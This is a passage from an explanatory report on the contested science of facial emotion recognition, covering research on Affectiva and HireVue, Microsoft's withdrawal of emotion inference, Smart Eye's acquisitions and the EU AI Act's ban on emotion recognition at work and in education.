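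The 70% describes how similar the regions were, not how often the software correctly identified someone's emotion. The videos showed where people were, but a guest at a wedding may smile out of happiness, politeness or awareness of the camera. Bownds also notes that the researchers used English emotion categories and studied the modern world, and does not think the results contradict Barrett.

*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a later experiment, addresses the disputed question more directly because it relates facial movements to what people experienced. The researchers analyzed 45,231 videos of people's reactions and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that differentiate emotional experiences. This suggests that faces carry more emotional information than the six standard configurations capture. However, the participants were from North America, Europe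 and Japan, so the experiment does not fill the gap in research on remote societies.

Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, examined the same meta-analysis as Durán and Fernández-Dols and reached the opposite conclusion. They estimated that the link between emotions and faces is up to 50% stronger than a typical finding in social psychology, and stronger than about three quarters of the effects reported in earlier meta-analyses in social and personality psychology. They also criticised leaving some studies out of the main analyses, including studies that followed changes within the same person and, for happiness, studies of amusement. They argued that including these studies would have made the link even stronger.

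The comparison with other effects is fair, and it shows that emotions and faces are related, which Barrett and colleagues never denied. But an effect can be large for social psychology, which mostly studies average differences, and still be far too small for judging an individual. The objection about studies of the same person matters more to companies. If each person has consistent habits of expression, software that learned a particular driver's face over several months might do better than these averages suggest. It would still need at least some data on what the driver was feeling.

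### Actors, machine learning and Barrett's role

Barrett is a party to this dispute. Her theory of constructed emotion holds that the brain uses past experience to assemble each instance of an emotion to suit the situation. The theory predicts that a given emotion will produce very different faces on different occasions, which is what the review found. The review's *Supplemental Material* describes the theory alongside its rivals. The supporting research also comes from a fairly small group of people. Fernández-Dols worked on the meta-analysis, the judo studies and the Trobriand study of Ekman's photographs, and Barrett co-wrote the Hadza research. These connections do not make the results wrong, and Witkower and colleagues accept that the meta-analysis was a service to the field. But the connections are a reason to give more weight to the published rates than to either side's description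 of them as "weak" or "robust".

Barrett also co-wrote Le Mau and colleagues' *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021). Many earlier studies had asked untrained people to pose an emotion after hearing a generic scenario. This study instead used photographs of professional actors responding to detailed scenarios. One group of participants rated how strongly each scenario evoked each of 13 emotions, while coders recorded the actors' facial movements. The actors' faces varied considerably within each emotion. Only fear, happiness and surprise had facial configurations that were even moderately reliable and specific.

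A second group of participants rated the emotions in the photographs, with and without the scenarios, and their answers changed with the context. The actors were performing, so the study provides little evidence of how faces move when people feel something. But it is a useful test of the stereotype, because actors portray emotions for a living and would be the people most likely to use a standard face for anger if there were one.

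Le Mau and colleagues used both supervised machine learning, in which a program learns from examples people have labelled, and unsupervised learning, in which it groups the data without labels. The distinction matters to the argument about AI because a supervised program trained on six emotion labels will sort new faces into those six emotions whether or not the categories are natural ones. Azari, Westlin, Barrett and colleagues had already asked, in *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* (2020), whether such methods can discover the truth about psychological categories.

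Barrett and colleagues returned to the question in a 2026 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. According to InternetUA, they examined machine-learning studies by researchers who think emotions have universal expressions and by those who think the brain constructs emotions. They concluded that the models had reproduced the assumptions and examples their designers put in, and so had not settled the debate. Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026) gives an early example of software confined to its categories, a program that in 2005 rated the Mona Lisa as 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry.

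The criticism also applies to Barrett's side, since a researcher who expects variety can find it by choosing varied scenarios. The remedy InternetUA reports is to test rival theories on the same diverse data, including voices, words and context as well as faces.

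## The call for a ban, the sale to Smart Eye and the law, 2019 to 2026

In December 2019, five months after Barrett and colleagues published their review, the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, asked governments to act on similar doubts. The first of twelve recommendations in its *2019 AI Now Report* was that regulators should ban affect recognition, the institute's term for emotion recognition, in "important decisions that impact people's lives and access to opportunities". The report's examples were deciding who gets an interview or a job, setting insurance prices, and assessing patients' pain or students' performance at school.

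The institute's two main reasons were weak science and bias. It called the scientific foundations "contested" in its recommendation, but claimed in the report's summary that the technique has "no sound scientific basis". The 2019 review better supports "contested", since it found some link between emotions and faces. The institute also argued that affect recognition amplifies differences of race and gender. According to Biometric Update's *AI Now calls for ban on affect recognition*, the institute thought employers were using it to screen applicants without accountability and in ways that tended to favour privileged groups.

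### What counts as an important decision

Affectiva's advertising research seems to fall outside the proposed ban. A panel member who smiles at a chocolate commercial loses nothing if the software misses the smile, and the resulting decision is about the commercial. The institute also wrote that until regulators acted, "AI companies should stop deploying it". Read literally, that covers every use, including advertising, but the rest of the recommendation is about high-stakes decisions, so the institute probably meant only those.

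It is less clear whether the institute's proposed ban would cover driver monitoring. Its definition includes personality, mental health and "other interior states" as well as emotions, and drowsiness might count as an interior state. But an alarm that wakes a driver is not a decision about anyone's opportunities. If a haulage company used the alarm records to dismiss drivers, or an insurer used them to set premiums, that use would resemble the institute's own examples.

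### HireVue and Microsoft drop facial analysis

The institute cited HireVue, an American company that sells video interviews to employers, as an example of a problematic use. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, HireVue's customers included Hilton and Unilever, and its software analysed candidates' facial movements, tone of voice and speech patterns. Candidates did not see their scores. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had already complained about the company to the US Federal Trade Commission.

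In reply, HireVue spokeswoman Kim Paone told Reuters that the technology had helped many candidates by removing "very significant human bias" from hiring. Human interviewers do misread faces and play favourites, but HireVue's claim needs evidence that the software is less biased than they are. A flawed program can also repeat the same mistake at every employer that uses it, and candidates who never see their scores cannot challenge them.

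In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had stopped analysing candidates' faces, saying that visual analysis added little to what its software could learn from their words. HireVue had used facial movements to predict performance at work, so it could judge their usefulness by whether they improved that prediction, without settling whether a smile means joy.

Others in the industry wanted limits rather than a general ban. The founder of a British company developing emotion-response technology supported AI Now's call, but the company warned that restrictions should be nuanced enough not to hamper all work in the field, according to the Ghanaian Times' *Emotion-detecting tech should be restricted by law*.

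In June 2022 Microsoft, which Barrett and colleagues had named alongside Affectiva, announced that it would stop inferring emotional states in Face, an Azure cloud service that let programmers analyse photographs. It also retired the service's estimates of age and gender and its detection of smiles, facial hair, hair and makeup. New customers lost access at once, and existing ones had until 30 June 2023. Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, cited privacy concerns, the lack of scientific consensus on what emotions are, and doubts about whether inferences hold across regions and groups of people.

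Microsoft's decision left open whether emotion recognition could work in some uses. A cloud service open to any programmer is hard to police because the same score might go into a game or a hiring system. Affectiva had more control over how clients used its scores in advertising tests.

### Smart Eye buys Affectiva

Affectiva stayed in the business but lost its independence. On 25 May 2021 Smart Eye, a Swedish maker of eye-tracking and driver-monitoring systems, agreed to buy the company for $73.5 million, with $67.5 million in new Smart Eye shares and $6 million in cash. The price was about 39% more than the $53 million Affectiva had raised from investors. Founders and employees presumably owned part of the company too, so the investors as a group probably made a modest return at best, and most of it depended on Smart Eye's share price.

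Smart Eye put Affectiva's revenue at about $5 million for the year to March 2021, with a gross margin of 86%. Smart Eye was therefore paying nearly fifteen times annual sales. Affectiva had 100 full-time staff, so it earned about $50,000 in revenue per employee, which may not have covered their pay even with an office in Cairo as well as Boston.

In its announcement of the deal, Smart Eye (2021) stated that 28% of the Fortune Global 500 used Affectiva's software to test advertisements and programmes. Even if all of Affectiva's revenue had come from those 140 companies, they would have paid an average of about $36,000 a year each. Many large companies evidently tried the software or bought it through a research firm, but few can have spent much on it. Press coverage of the AI Now report had suggested that the emotion-detection industry might already be worth $20 billion. That estimate must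 either include much besides face-reading or be far too high.

Smart Eye bought Affectiva mainly for the car market, where the two companies competed. Smart Eye already had 84 production contracts with carmakers and expected driver monitoring to grow into "interior sensing", which covers the whole cabin. The journalist Kirsten Korosec explained in *Emotion-detection software startup Affectiva acquired for $73.5M* that interior sensing could also offer services in response to the occupants' emotional state. Smart Eye also wanted Affectiva's advertising business, which it thought would fit with the eye trackers it sold to researchers.

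The sale closed in June 2021. Affectiva kept its name for advertising and media research, while its automotive software became part of Smart Eye's products. That October Smart Eye agreed to pay $46.6 million for iMotions, the research-software firm that had offered Affdex to scientists. Smart Eye now owned the emotion software, one of its main distributors to laboratories, and the eye trackers that researchers often use with it.

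El Kaliouby was to become Smart Eye's deputy chief executive. The Org's *Rana El Kaliouby* lists her in that role and as an AI adviser to the company. She has since moved into investment. XPRIZE's *Dr. Rana el Kaliouby* lists her as co-founder and managing partner of Blue Tulip Ventures, which backs young AI companies.

### Why European cars now watch their drivers

Driver monitoring had a great commercial advantage over emotion recognition because European law was about to require it. The EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019 requires carmakers to fit drowsiness and distraction warnings. Drowsiness warnings became compulsory for new vehicle types in July 2022 and for all new vehicles in July 2024. Distraction warnings followed for new types in July 2024 and for all new vehicles in July 2026. In its interim report for the third quarter of 2023, Smart Eye credited these rules with much of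 its growth and said demand was the highest it had ever seen.

Neither warning requires a car to identify an emotion. A drowsiness system can work from the driver's steering, without a camera. A distraction system tracks the driver's gaze. Above 50 km/h, it must warn a driver who has looked down for about three and a half seconds.

However, the camera that follows a driver's gaze also films the face, so a carmaker that has installed one to satisfy the regulation could add emotion scores through software. The safety regulation restricts this to some extent, because its warning systems may not continuously record data, keep more than they need or pass data to third parties. A service that adjusted the music to a driver's mood would need its own justification under data-protection law and the AI Act.

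### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Since 2 February 2025, its Article 5(1)(f) has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Two days after the ban took effect, the European Commission approved its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which explain how it interprets the ban but do not bind the courts.

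The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* traces the ban to the unequal power between employers and workers and between schools and students. The Act's preamble also gives scientific grounds: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. These are three of Barrett and colleagues' four conditions, and the preamble leaves out only validity.

The ban applies only to inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour. This includes faces, voices and the way someone types, but not the content of a written message. The preamble lists eleven emotions as examples, including every emotion that Affdex scored except fear, but the list is not exhaustive. The Commission also treats attitudes as emotions, so a company cannot avoid the ban by saying that it measures attitudes.

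Under the Act, noting a plainly visible expression is not emotion recognition. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* gives the example that software may detect that someone is smiling, but concluding that the person is happy counts as emotion recognition. This distinction may be hard to maintain in practice. A shop that counted its cashiers' smiles could claim to measure only facial movements, but the exemption ends once someone uses the counts to infer how the cashiers feel.

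The Act classes pain and fatigue as physical states rather than emotions, so the ban does not cover software that detects a tired pilot or lorry driver. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that tiredness and emotion can look alike on a face and that the Act does not explain how to treat moods. Both objections are reasonable. A system trained to notice drooping eyelids and a slack expression might well respond to sadness too.

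The Commission interprets the medical and safety exception narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, not property or profits, and an employer must show an explicit need. Therapeutic systems must be approved medical devices. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) points out that software for detecting burnout or depression among staff remains banned. An employer therefore cannot justify monitoring employees' moods as a way to help them.

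Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but classed as high-risk. Providers must manage risks, document how the system works, declare its accuracy and make human oversight possible. Whoever uses the system must inform the people exposed to it. The accuracy requirement may be weaker than it appears, because a company could report how often its software agrees with human coders without showing that either is right about what people feel.

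The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules for uses such as emotion recognition until December 2027 at the latest. The proposal left the ban and the duty to inform people unchanged.

Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The enforcement case that the Future of Privacy Forum discusses predates the AI Act. In 2022 Hungary's data-protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken privacy law by using AI to analyse emotions in the voices of customers and employees. It fined the bank and ordered it to stop the analysis. The authority stressed that employees are in a weak position to object, which is also the main argument behind the later ban. European regulators can still use privacy law against emotion recognition, as they could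 before the Act.

### Four uses under the Act

The ban should not apply to a paid advertising panel whose members watch commercials at home, because they are neither employees nor students in any ordinary sense. But the Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, so it would be unwise for a company to test commercials on its own staff. Software that scores viewers' joy or disgust is high-risk, and the viewers must know about it. Affectiva already asked for permission, so the paperwork would probably be a larger burden than informing viewers. A client who wanted only a curve of viewers' smiles might avoid the high-risk rules, as long as nobody used the curve to infer joy.

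Software that measures only a driver's drowsiness raises few legal problems. If it also scores anger, it counts as a high-risk system in a private car. In a delivery van, where the driver is at work, it is banned unless the employer can show that the anger score is needed to protect life or health, which is difficult given the research on faces and feelings. Even if the system is lawful for safety, the employer may not use its data for another purpose, such as the driver's annual review.

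The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace also applies to job interviews, because the Commission counts recruitment as part of the workplace. An employer in the EU may not score a candidate's enthusiasm from their face or voice. HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* notes that the ban covers probation periods too. Software that assesses only a transcript of the interview is outside the ban, but the Act treats AI used to select job candidates as high-risk. HireVue's switch from analysing faces to analysing words would therefore have moved it from a banned practice to a regulated one.

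A classroom camera that tells the teacher which pupils seem angry is also illegal, and the same ban covers emotion recognition in admissions tests. How the ban applies to online teaching is less clear. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* reports that the guidelines allow emotion detection in an online language course, whereas the Dutch data-protection authority interprets the ban as covering distance learning. The two positions may be compatible if the language course is a consumer product and the distance learning belongs to a school or university. The Future of Privacy Forum says it is also unclear whether the ban covers exam software that watches for cheating but can identify emotions too.

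It can be difficult to keep workers out of a lawful system in call centres. Under the guidelines, a company may track its customers' emotions by voice, but an employee is also on every such call. The Commission says the company must make sure it is not tracking employees and have sufficient safeguards. Yet if the software marks a customer as furious after talking to a particular agent, a manager can easily treat that as a judgement of the agent. The ban would not obviously stop this, because the software has not inferred the agent's emotions.

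### What Smart Eye sells in 2026

Commercial interest in emotion recognition continued despite the scientific criticism and the law. In an August 2026 press release, Smart Eye (2026) still listed Affectiva's "Emotion AI" as its product for media analytics, alongside driver monitoring, interior sensing, eye trackers and the iMotions software.

The group's growth, though, is in cars. Quartr's *Smart Eye (SEYE) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026) reports first-quarter sales of 126.5 million Swedish kronor, 40% more than a year earlier. Automotive sales more than doubled, adjusted for currency changes and acquisitions, while the behavioural research business had a weaker quarter. The group had lost 172.8 million kronor after tax in 2025, according to Quartr's *Smart Eye (SEYE) Q4 2025 earnings summary*, and was counting on the European driver-monitoring rules to raise sales in 2026. By the third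 quarter it had an operating profit, which Smart Eye's *Interim Report Q3 January* (2026) attributes to growing royalties.

Smart Eye also bought Sightic Analytics to expand into detecting impairment, and it has won contracts for systems that recognise drivers affected by alcohol. Quartr mentions a major order from a police authority. Affectiva had once refused security work where people could not opt in, and a driver stopped by the police may have little choice. But the order is probably for impairment tests, whose results a blood or breath sample can check, rather than emotion recognition.

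In November 2026 Smart Eye (2026) announced the first orders for a driver-monitoring camera that sits behind the instrument display. The first production order is worth an estimated 75 million kronor. The design lets carmakers add a camera without changing how the dashboard looks. Drivers may not notice the camera, so they will depend on the carmaker to tell them whether it measures only their attention or also their emotions.
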